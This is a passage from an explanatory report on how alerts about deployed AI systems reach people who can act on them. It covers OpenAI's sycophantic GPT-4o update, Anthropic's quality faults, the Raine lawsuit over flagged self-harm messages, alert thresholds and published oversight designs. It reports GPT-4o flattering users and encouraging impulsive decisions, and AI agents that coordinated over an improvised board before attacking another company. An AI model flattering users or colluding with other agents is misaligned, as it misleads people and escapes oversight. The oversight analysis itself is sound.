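OpenAI has also added responses that fall between a ban and a call to the police. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). OpenAI also announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that several such endings might lead it to pause the account. These steps can also do harm, but a mistaken pause is much easier to undo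 than a mistaken arrest. Teenagers will also lose access to practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Adults whom the age-prediction software mistakes for teenagers can correct the error by proving their age to an outside company.

### Updates that users caught before tests did

Warnings about ordinary quality problems also go unheeded, and here companies have published fuller accounts of what went wrong.

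On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described this in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

The first warning came before release, when some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the formal evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test comparing a small group of users on the new version with others on the old one. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

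OpenAI responded quickly after release. It monitored early use and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model's behaviour was a problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

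Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took longer to find a less obvious set of faults later that year. According to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first began on 5 August, when software sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other interfered with how the model selected its next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

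Users complained throughout, and complaints rose sharply on 29 August. Anthropic knew about them but did not connect them with that day's routine change. Its evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples to study. Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the servers customers use, and better tools for investigating feedback.

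A similar episode followed in 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its programming assistant, Claude Code, to three more changes. In March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the assistant respond faster. A second change was supposed to discard old reasoning once after a long break in a session, but a bug made it discard reasoning on every later turn, so the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. In April a new instruction to keep answers short made its code worse. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback or reproduce the problems internally.

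| Change | Went live | Company began to undo it | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophantic update | 24–25 April 2025 | 28 April | 3–4 |
| Claude: requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: faulty word selection | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9–10 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
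| Claude Code: reasoning discarded | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: shorter answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users within two days and was obvious to many of them, which helps explain the short delay. The two longest delays had different causes. The routing error affected very few requests at first. The lower reasoning default was a deliberate trade of quality for speed, so Anthropic had to be persuaded that its choice was wrong. The delays for the other faults were between 4 and 15 days. Seven changes at two companies are far too few to establish a pattern, and all the dates come from the companies.

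OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy that users noticed in GPT-4o, partly because the training and the A/B test both relied on user approval. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it believed that this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It then took users' approval in the A/B test as a reason to launch. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a test of whether they like the answers may reward the behaviour that should have stopped the release. More testers would not have fixed that. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy, or a rule that gave the expert testers' doubts more weight.

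Some of the Claude faults were hard to see in average error rates. Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers are normally poor, and a fault raises this to 50 percent for the 0.8 percent of requests it affects. The overall rate rises only to about 5.4 percent, which looks like normal daily variation. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later ones were likely to go there too. A programmer could therefore get poor answers to half of an afternoon's requests while the company's average barely changed. Anthropic could have caught this sooner by counting users who had several bad answers in a row.

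Users also test a system in ways its makers do not, with long projects, old conversations and unusual combinations of settings. They remember how well the same task went last week, but they rarely know which change caused the problem. The company knows what it changed, but it receives complaints every day, even when nothing is wrong. In both years, Anthropic had trouble connecting a rise in complaints to a particular change. A dated list of changes beside a daily count of complaints would have helped, though the effects of several changes made within a few days would still have been hard to separate.

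An organisation can receive a warning sign without recognising it. This reportedly happened before a 2026 security incident at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over the company's governance, writes that an OpenAI team noticed AI agents exchanging messages on an improvised board months before the agents attacked another company, but did not understand the significance.

### Flagged messages in *Raine v. OpenAI*

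People read the alert in the Tumbler Ridge case. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that nobody did anything with the alerts in their son's case.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of their son Adam's messages for self-harm content between December 2024 and April 2025, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. They allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week to more than twenty, and that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

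OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer of November 2025 and attributed any harm to misuse of ChatGPT. It argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by getting around its protections. Gizmodo reported that the company had already acknowledged outside court that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

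If the Raines' account is accurate, OpenAI had a monitoring signal and a confidence score for each message that could have served as a risk metric, but it had no threshold that triggered action. A rule such as "ten flagged messages from one user in a week go to a trained reviewer" would have produced an alert well before April. Whether that rule would be workable across all of ChatGPT depends on how many other users would meet it, and neither side gives that number. OpenAI points to its 100 or more referrals to help, but these went only to the person at risk, and repeating the same response so many times suggests that it was not working.

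In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which include notices to parents when software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager. A year later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that these protections had not worked as intended. The notices had at least moved the alert beyond the conversation, but someone still had to check that parents received it.

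KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported in late 2026 that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company on 14 October 2026, and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time.

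In another case, a woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. This position is consistent with OpenAI's hundreds of referrals to the police, because the company may voluntarily make referrals that no law requires. But it can also narrow that practice again without anyone's approval.

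### How often do people notice first?

These cases are public because people died, families sued or a company decided to publish. They show how a response can fail, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often that happens. If a reviewer at OpenAI read a flagged chat, called the police and prevented a killing, the public would probably never hear of it. The same is true if a reviewer wrongly closed an alert and the user then lost interest.

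Incident databases only partly correct for this, because they rely on outside reports and define incidents differently. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm, while the independent AI Incident Database also accepts near harm. An account that was flagged and banned, with no attack afterwards, would not meet the OECD's definition. Aviation and other mature high-risk fields systematically collect reports of near misses, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

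A company's internal records are a better source for a denominator. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident database from June 2020 to February 2024. The study selected hundreds of thousands of resolved or mitigated incidents that involved generative AI services or had terms such as "GPT" or "LLM" in their titles. For comparison, it drew an equal number from other cloud services.

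People, mainly engineers and customers, reported 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents, and automated monitors found the rest. For other services, people reported 13.7 percent of incidents.

Automated alerts were also less reliable for generative AI, where 11.0 percent were false alarms, than for other services, where 3.8 percent were. People's reports of generative AI incidents were wrong less often, at 6.6 percent. When false alarms are excluded, people reported about 39 percent of generative AI incidents, a slightly larger share than before. User reports should therefore not be dismissed as less reliable than automated alerts.

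Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to immaturity. Of the generative AI services, 45.9 percent were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 incidents detected, compared with 74 for other services. The data end in early 2024, and monitoring may well have improved since then. But the services have also changed a great deal, so their problems may now be harder to detect.

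Human reports took longer to act on. Staff reassigned 14.3 percent of human-reported incidents to a different team, compared with 9.3 percent of those reported by automated monitors. An automated alert usually named the failing service and often linked to a troubleshooting guide, whereas a customer might know only that the answers had become strange. Generative AI incidents as a whole took about 72 percent longer to mitigate than other incidents. Microsoft did not allow the researchers to publish the actual times or the exact number of incidents.

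Most of these incidents had little to do with dangerous use. Two of the researchers classified a smaller set of severe incidents by hand and agreed closely in their labels. About half involved poor performance, such as slow or failing services, and another 35.7 percent involved failed deployments. Only 14.5 percent concerned invalid output, including the 3.8 percent in which a content filter malfunctioned. Users often found the invalid output first, which fits the experience of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the 38.3 percent figure covers all kinds of cloud faults at one company, so it can't be used to estimate how often people are first to notice a violent user, a suicidal teenager or a sycophantic model.

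The remaining 61.7 percent also doesn't measure the monitors' detection rate, because the database contains only reported incidents. If monitors and people both missed another 20 incidents for every 100 recorded, the monitors would have caught about 51 percent of the total, before subtracting their false alarms. The actual number of missed incidents could be much lower or higher, and it can't be determined from a count of reported ones.

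## How does a risk signal reach someone with authority to act?

In most of the cases above, people or software noticed the problem early, but the response came late or not at all. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes two processes that human oversight needs, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which interventions are available. Intervention means having the opportunity, ability and resources to stop, override or change the system. Anthropic's engineers could have corrected their servers on any day in August 2025, but for weeks they did not know what to correct. By contrast, the OpenAI employees who reportedly wanted to alert Canadian police knew about the account but had to ask managers to act.

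A triggered review has to connect the two. For the retailer's refund tool, this takes nine steps:

1. Software logs every refund and any matching return.
2. At midnight it computes the share of the day's refunds that have no return record.
3. It compares that share with the 2 percent threshold.
4. If the share is higher, it grades the breach as ordinary or urgent.
5. It sends an alert to the head of customer operations, or to her deputy when she is away.
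6. She has one working day to answer an ordinary alert and one hour to answer an urgent one.
7. She pauses refunds, rolls the assistant back to an earlier version, restricts what it may do, or accepts the risk for a fixed period.
8. She writes down the decision and her reasons.
9. Staff change the rule or the system, and someone tests the change before the alert closes.

### One breach from start to finish

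Suppose the release that wrongly accepts "I posted it yesterday" as proof of a return goes out on a Monday, this time with the loop running. On Tuesday the assistant pays 217 refunds, 5 of which have no return record.

Nobody can see those five until the retailer joins two sets of records, because the payment system records refunds and the warehouse system records returns. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, monitoring gets worse when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. If the warehouse's scans arrived two days late, honest returns would look like missing ones. If they never arrived, the later steps would have no return data to use.

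Software then computes the day's share, 2.3 percent. Without that number, staff would have only 217 log entries, and each of the five would look like a parcel the warehouse had scanned late. The number also has to track a particular harm. In *R-BED*, an untested proposal for evaluating deployed AI systems, Srivastava (2026) writes that a signal with no link to a specific claim about the system and a specific consequence "is a metric, not a monitor". For example, staff could easily chart the average length of the assistant's answers, but they wouldn't know what to do when it rose.

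Since 2.3 percent is above the threshold, it should trigger an alert. A retailer with a metric but no threshold would need someone to decide each morning whether the figure was bad enough to report, and that person could easily put it off another day. The Raines allege a failure of this kind in their complaint.

The software grades this breach as ordinary because the sums are small. How far a metric is from its threshold is a poor guide to severity on its own. Srivastava grades a failure by the harm it could do before counting any safeguards, and treats every irreversible harm as high-consequence. In an invented example about a refund assistant like the retailer's, showing one customer's account to another is high-consequence because nobody can undo it, but an unauthorised refund is not high-consequence. Without grades, a leaked home address would wait in the same queue as a $12 refund, or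 staff would have to respond at night to every late parcel.

The alert goes to the head of customer operations by name. If it went to a shared mailbox, each reader could assume that someone else would deal with it. Morgan (2026) argues that companies must link alerts to named owners and escalation paths, or the alerts will remain "passive system signals". The named person also needs the means to act, and Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises assigning responsibility only where control exists. A compliance analyst without access to the refund tool would have to spend Wednesday finding someone with access.

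*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, calls for defined response times on the route from an automated alert to a reviewer. For example, a reviewer might have until the end of Wednesday to answer. Without a deadline, she has to weigh the alert against everything else in her inbox, and nobody can tell whether her answer is late.

On Wednesday morning she reads all five conversations. A late scan explains one refund, and in the other four the assistant took the customer's word. What she can do next depends on her authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that reviewers be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back pending actions. Without such authority, according to Jarmak, an advisory review can record a rejection while the rejected action remains possible. If her role at the retailer were only advisory,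 she would write "refunds should stop" in a log and the assistant would keep paying them.

She chooses to roll back to last week's version. Engineers often prefer this because it is quick. Chen and colleagues found that code bugs caused 21.5 percent of the severe generative AI incidents they studied at Microsoft, but that engineers resolved only 7.6 percent by fixing code and 15.2 percent by restoring earlier software or settings. Rolling back works only if the retailer kept the old version and its vendor still offers the old model, and it doesn't recover money that customers have already received.

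A restriction would have let refunds continue, but it has to block the route to harm. Srivastava points out that running a system for only 5 percent of cases limits the scale of a failure without preventing it. If the retailer offered automatic refunds to one customer in twenty, the assistant would still refund any of them who merely claimed to have posted a parcel. A check in the payment system, outside the language model, would stop those payments whatever the customer said.

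Accepting the risk is sometimes right, as it would be if all five refunds had been late scans. Srivastava requires a reason, an approver and an expiry date for each exception to the proposal's rules. The expiry date matters most, because an acceptance without one can turn into the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

She spends ten minutes writing up the decision, recording the five conversations, the release she suspects, the rollback and the time. *AI Application Operations* (2026) recommends logging each response and linking it to the signal that prompted it. Without that link, whoever receives the next alert in June cannot tell whether a colleague has already investigated the same pattern, or which version of the assistant that colleague examined.

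The rollback has stopped the losses, but next week's release could bring them back, so the policy committee's chair approves by email a new rule that every refund needs a return record. The developers build a check for that record into the payment system. Srivastava would not consider the incident closed until the retailer had also changed its tests, and for high-consequence failures would want someone outside the team that made the fix to verify it. The retailer adds "I posted it yesterday" to the phrases it tests on every release. The new rule and the check take effect the following Monday, seven days after the faulty release.

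### If nobody answers, and when the alert can close

The head of customer operations may be ill on Wednesday, and her deputy may be on a plane, so the retailer has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers an alert. If the alert stays open, the retailer has in effect accepted the risk without anyone deciding to.

Srivastava's design avoids this by giving every permission to operate an end date. A system loses its permission unless a named person renews it, because "an expired authorization is no authorization". The retailer could apply the same rule to a single alert. If nobody answers the alert, it could go to the chief operating officer at the end of Wednesday, and at noon on Thursday the software could start holding all refunds for staff to approve. The default should be the safest state the business can sustain, which does not always mean switching the system off. A pharmacy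 whose assistant arranges urgent deliveries, for example, would do better to pass customers to a person than to leave them with an error message.

A reviewer's repeated failure to respond is a warning sign, because it may mean that the reviewer has too many alerts. Srivastava writes that "an unreviewed signal is not a monitored signal", and therefore treats exceeded review capacity as grounds for escalation.

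Alerts also need a rule for when they clear, and the level that clears an alert should be lower than the level that raises it. Suppose a partial fix leaves the retailer's daily figure at 2.3, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 and then 2.2 percent. If 2 percent both raises and clears alerts, the software raises three alerts and closes two of them in five days. The reviewer could mistake each closure for a recovery, though the figure is still more than three times the normal 0.5 percent. If the alert closes only after three days at or below 1 percent, the reviewer gets one alert, which stays open until the figure is close to normal.

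The gap makes restrictions last longer, and a second fault can go unnoticed while an alert is already open, so the software should still notify the reviewer if the figure jumps during that time. If she had paused refunds altogether, the count of bad refunds would have been zero whether or not the fault was fixed. Clearing the alert would then require other evidence, such as a test of the repaired assistant. In one scenario in *Building the ethical AI framework of the future*, a fairness problem blocks a release and opens a repair ticket with examples of the failure, and a reviewer approves the release only after it passes the tests again.

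### The effect on the average lag

The retailer went from a faulty release to a working rule in 7 days, whereas its average change waits 75 days for the calendar review and everything after it. Some changes will not raise an alert, however. If d is the share that the loop detects, the average lag in days is

7d + 75(1 − d).

| Share detected (d) | Average lag | Days due to undetected changes |
|---|---|---|
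| 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 34.2 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 13.8 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 |

At d = 0.6, undetected changes account for 30 of the 34 days, so deciding instantly on every alert would save only about 4 days. Raising d to 0.9 would save 20. A retailer that can fund only one improvement should usually work on detecting more changes, for example by adding a metric for disclosed addresses, rather than on speeding up reviews.

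Microsoft's monitors detected 61.7 percent of recorded generative AI incidents, so a value near 0.6 is not especially pessimistic. Microsoft's rate would give an average of 33 days, although cloud faults may be easier or harder to detect than a change in how an assistant treats its customers.

The formula makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that a detected change gets a new rule or check within the 7 days. If the reviewer decides in a week but sends the repair through the ordinary 30-day process, detected changes wait 37 days and the average at d = 0.6 rises to 52 days. The approval by email therefore helped the retailer as much as the quick decision did. The second assumption is that the committee notices every undetected change at its next meeting. Changes that the metrics miss are probably harder for the committee to notice too. If it has only a 50% chance of noticing each one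 at each meeting, these changes wait 165 days on average, and the overall average at d = 0.6 is 70 days.

### Four published designs

Several authors published designs for such loops in 2026. The four designs below focus on different steps, and the evidence for them ranges from a small experiment to none.

The monitoring guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* are the most detailed on detection. Under these guidelines, organisations should set a target for the average time to detection and decide what follows if they miss it, such as an external audit. They should also write down how many false alarms and missed problems they will tolerate. They may merge duplicate alerts to spare reviewers, but no filter may hide a high-severity alert or a new kind of anomaly. The guidelines draw on existing standards and earlier research, and nobody has tested them as a set. They contain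 much less on what the recipient of an alert may do.

Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, proposes "governance from metrics", in which an organisation treats compliance as something to measure continuously and not as the result of an occasional audit. In Dussert's software, GOVLLM, other language models act as judges and score each answer from 0 to 1 on criteria such as privacy and transparency. Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The overall score is the weighted sum of the criterion scores sᵢ:

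S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Each criterion also has its own minimum, because an average can hide a serious weakness. A model that falls below any minimum gets no more work of that type, however high its overall score. Suppose the retailer gives order information a weight of 0.5, courtesy 0.3 and evidence for refunds 0.2, and the assistant scores 0.95, 0.98 and 0.40. Its overall score is a healthy 0.85, even though it is giving refunds without enough evidence. A minimum of 0.7 for refund evidence would catch this. GOVLLM also requires a person to approve a model before it goes into use, suspends the model automatically if its score drops too far, and asks a person to decide when the judges disagree strongly.

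Dussert tested the judges but not the whole loop. Four small models served as judges, answering yes-or-no questions about 49 example conversations with known answers. Each judge saw the questions in three different orders. On average, the best judge gave the expected answer 69.1 percent of the time and the worst 51.5 percent, barely better than chance. Changing the order of the questions cut the best judge's score on privacy from 77.5 to 52.5 percent. A panel that assigned each criterion to its strongest judge reached 72.6 percent. But Dussert chose those judges using the same 49 cases, and a panel chosen that way cannot score below the best single judge on those cases, so the gain may not carry over to new conversations. The automatic suspension works in the software, but Dussert has not validated it on data from live use.

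The lowest layer of Morgan's AI Governance Control Stack keeps a versioned record of the model, its data and the policy in force, so that staff can reconstruct the rules under which the system made a decision. Higher layers collect evidence that each control works, log explanations of decisions and monitor for drift. At the top, a breach leads to an investigation, a rollback or some other human intervention. New versions must pass predefined checks before release. The record of policy versions is especially useful against governance lag because it shows which rules were in force when the system changed. Morgan describes the design as conceptual and says it still needs testing in real companies.

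*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) focuses on grading systems. Its framework places each system in one of five states, ranging from "Deployable" through "Restricted", "Reassessment Required" and "Escalated Governance" to "Blocked". The state depends on gaps in error rates between demographic groups, disagreement between fairness measures, and how much that disagreement changes when the model's decision cut-off moves slightly. A weighted score summarises these inputs, and a higher score means more confidence in the system.

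Alsayed applied the framework to three versions of a face-recognition model, using FairFace, a public collection of face images. The original scored 0.48 and was classified as "Escalated Governance". A version trained on more balanced batches of faces scored 0.71 and was classified as "Restricted", and a third version scored 0.52 and needed reassessment. The results also depended heavily on the cut-off, since moving it from 0.70 to 0.80 changed the state from "Reassessment Required" to "Deployable". The scores need checking, because weighting the published inputs equally gives 0.48, 0.67 and 0.50, and no single set of positive weights produces both 0.48 and 0.71. The exercise shows how the framework sorts models, but it involved no live system, alerts or reviewers.

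| Design | What starts a response | What follows | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* | A breach, or detection slower than the target | Escalation, possibly an external audit | Nothing yet |
| Dussert | A score below a minimum, or disagreement between judges | Automatic suspension, or a human decision | Judges only, on 49 cases |
| Morgan | Drift past a threshold | A named owner investigates or rolls back | Nothing yet |
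| Alsayed | Unstable or unequal error rates | One of five deployment states | Three versions of one face-recognition model |

None of the four sets a time limit for the human decision or specifies what happens if nobody responds. A company that adopted one of them as written could detect a problem promptly and grade it correctly, but still leave it waiting indefinitely for a decision.

### Measuring the loop itself

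The retailer can judge its loop by three numbers, and each can mislead.

Staff can usually work out the time to detection only afterwards, by comparing the alert with a dated list of releases. For the faulty release, it was about two days. The average detection time covers only problems that somebody eventually found, so a loop that catches obvious faults within hours and misses everything else will have a short average. Srivastava proposes reserving some effort for random audits and treating silence from an unmonitored part of the system as unresolved, not as evidence of safety. The retailer could run such audits by reading a random sample of conversations that raised no alert.

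Time to decision is easier to measure because software can record when an alert is raised and when someone decides how to respond. The slowest decisions matter more than the average, which can hide a long delay. If nine alerts are answered in one day each and a tenth takes 41 days, the average is 5 days. A short time to decision can mean that reviewers are closing alerts too quickly to assess them, for example in twenty seconds each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends tracking how long approvals wait in the queue and how long reviewers spend on each one.

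The share of alerts that lead to a change shows whether the alert process has any effect. If 6 of 40 alerts in a quarter led to a new rule, a repair or a restriction, the share is 15 percent. A share near zero may mean that most alerts are false or that the reviewer accepts every flagged risk. A share near 100 percent may also be a bad sign, because the threshold may be so high that only blatant faults reach it. Someone has to read a few closed alerts to find out which explanation is right.

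Planted faults give a more direct test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slipping known errors into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. The retailer could have a tester claim refunds for parcels that never existed, then see whether the alert arrives and how long the answer takes. A few successes are weak evidence of reliability. In Srivastava's invented refund example, ten drills all succeed, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate still reaches down to 69 percent.

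Srivastava also gives a way to combine such results. The chance that the loop contains a failure is the chance of detecting it, times the chance of acting in time once it is detected, times the chance that the action works. If the retailer detects 90 percent of refund faults, acts in time on 80 percent of those and succeeds in 95 percent of those cases, it contains about 68 percent of all faults. If nobody ever acts in time, it contains none, however good its detection is. The remaining harm could be larger than the 68 percent suggests if the metrics mostly catch harmless faults.

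### Should software be able to switch the system off?

The strongest reason for automatic shut-off is speed. Suppose customers have shared the "I posted it yesterday" trick online, and the alert arrives at midnight on a Friday. If the assistant pays 100 false refunds a day at $50 each, and the head of customer operations answers on Monday evening, the retailer loses nearly $14,000. Stopping refunds for the same period would send about 600 requests to telephone staff. At five minutes each and $25 an hour, handling them would cost $1,250, so an automatic stop would pay for itself even if only one such alert in ten were real.

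For an ordinary breach like Tuesday's, however, the retailer does better to wait for a person. Four false refunds a day cost at most $200, or about $550 over the same long weekend, which is less than the cost of stopping. A person can also see that one of the five refunds was a late scan.

Having people decide also avoids some problems with automatic shut-off. Of the automated alerts for generative AI in Microsoft's records, 11 percent were false alarms, and in 19.7 percent of the severe incidents the service recovered on its own. Automatic shut-off would have added an interruption in at least some of those cases. Anyone who works out what moves the metric could also shut the service down by deliberately behaving badly enough. Automatic shut-off is also unreliable if its metric is inaccurate. Suspensions based on Dussert's weakest judge, for example, would be close to random.

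But the arithmetic leaves out a human bias against stopping a popular tool. Stopping it causes immediate complaints, while nobody sees the harm that the stop prevents. A reviewer under pressure to keep the service running may repeatedly ask for another day of data. An automatic stop removes the first decision from the reviewer, but it must operate independently of the system it controls. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the main data and the recovery copies. A switch that depends on the faulty assistant would be useless for the same reason.

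Most systems work best when software can tighten the limits but only people can loosen them. A mistaken restriction then lasts only until someone reviews it, and an identifiable person is responsible for any decision to resume. This works when the automatic step is narrow and easy to undo. For an urgent breach, the retailer's software could hold each refund until a staff member approves it, which would stop most of the losses over the weekend without refusing any honest customer.

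## Where should thresholds be set, and when should they be reset?

The retailer chose a threshold of 2 percent for its refund metric. At 0.6 percent, its reviewer would have received an alert every few days. Any threshold involves a tradeoff between missed problems and false alarms. The right threshold depends on how rare the problem is, how serious each kind of error is and how much the metric varies by chance, all of which can change after the threshold is set.

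### Why most alerts about rare harm are false

Suppose a chat service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, and 100 of them are harmful. Its detector has a 95 percent detection rate, so it flags 95 of the harmful conversations. It also has a 1 percent false alarm rate, so it flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Staff receive 10,094 alerts, but only 95 are for harmful conversations, a precision of under 1 percent.

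If b is the share of conversations that are harmful, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

When harm is rare, precision depends almost entirely on how F compares with bD. Here bD is about 0.01 percent, so F has to fall to about 0.01 percent before half of the alerts are real. The service could lower F to that level by making the detector stricter. If that reduced the detection rate to 70 percent, the detector would raise about 170 alerts a day, 41 percent of them real, but it would miss 30 harmful conversations a day instead of 5.

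The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of expecting a "95 percent" detector to be right most of the time without asking how common the harm is. Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies this to software that detects computer break-ins. Its example is a small office whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. At that same false alarm rate, a detector that flagged only 70 percent of the intruders' records would be right in 58 percent of its alerts. If the detector flagged all 20 but had a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alerts would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

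The article also assumes that a security officer stops trusting a detector once about half of its alerts are false. This assumption is weaker because it comes from studies of power stations and factories, but the arithmetic does not depend on it and has held up. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security centre where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to true attacks. That is far worse than the one in 106 at the imaginary chat service, though a single centre may not be typical.

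Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires better evidence. Suppose the service adds a second detector with the same error rates and raises an alert only when both flag a conversation. If their mistakes were independent, the pair would catch 90 of the 100 harmful conversations with about 100 false alarms, a precision of 47 percent. Real detectors tend to make mistakes on the same cases, such as a crime novelist's research, so the gain would be smaller.

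### What each error costs

Let p be the probability that a given conversation is harmful, c_false the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a miss. Raising an alert costs (1 − p) × c_false on average, and staying silent costs p × c_miss. An alert is worth raising when

(1 − p) × c_false < p × c_miss,

which rearranges to

p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss).

The threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent, if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad.

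The same weights can be used to compare detector settings. In the table, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 50.

| Setting | False alarms a day | Misses a day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 9,999 | 5 | 10,249 |
| 70% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 100 | 30 | 1,600 |

With these weights on misses and false alarms, the more sensitive setting is worse than having no detector. Compared with the stricter setting, it catches 25 more harmful conversations but raises about 9,900 more false alarms, or 396 for each extra catch. So it makes sense only if a miss is at least 396 times as bad as a false alarm, which could well be true of a planned killing.

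The rule depends on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that p is a real probability, so that about 2 in 100 conversations scored at 2 percent turn out to be harmful. A detector's confidence score may not meet this standard, and someone has to check it against known cases to find out. The second is that an alert always prevents the harm. If it does so only half the time, each alert is worth half as much, and the threshold rises from 2 to 3.8 percent.

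Estimating the harm from each kind of error is much harder than the algebra. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alert triggers. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as having an employee read a conversation needlessly, but only 20 times as harmful as sending the police to an innocent person's home. The rule then sets the threshold at 0.1 percent for reading the conversation and 4.8 percent for calling the police. One detector can therefore need several thresholds, and an organisation that argues about a single threshold may be confusing two decisions.

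The cost of a miss is even harder to estimate. Severe misses are rare, so there is little data on them, and much of the harm falls on other people. The retailer pays for its own bad refunds, but the customer bears most of the harm from a leaked home address. A company that counts only its own losses will set c_miss too low and its threshold too high. The cost of a false alarm isn't constant, since the hundredth of the day also wears down the reviewer's attention. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive for security teams because most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

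An organisation that can't agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can still apply the rule in reverse, by working out the ratio its threshold implies. A threshold of p treats a miss as (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm, so a team that alerts only above 10 percent is treating one miss as equal to nine false alarms. Managers may be able to tell that this ratio is wrong even if they couldn't have proposed one themselves.

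Developers of the most advanced AI models rarely supply the numbers that such a calculation needs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that decisions about acceptable risk rest on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, rather than on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0 percent on whether it states its risk tolerance as a quantified probability multiplied by a quantified severity. The framework mentions "millions of deaths" but gives no probability for them. A reasonable defence is that a precise probability for something that has never happened may be little better than a guess. But without even a rough range, outsiders can't check whether a developer treats two equally serious risks alike.

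### Telling a change from noise

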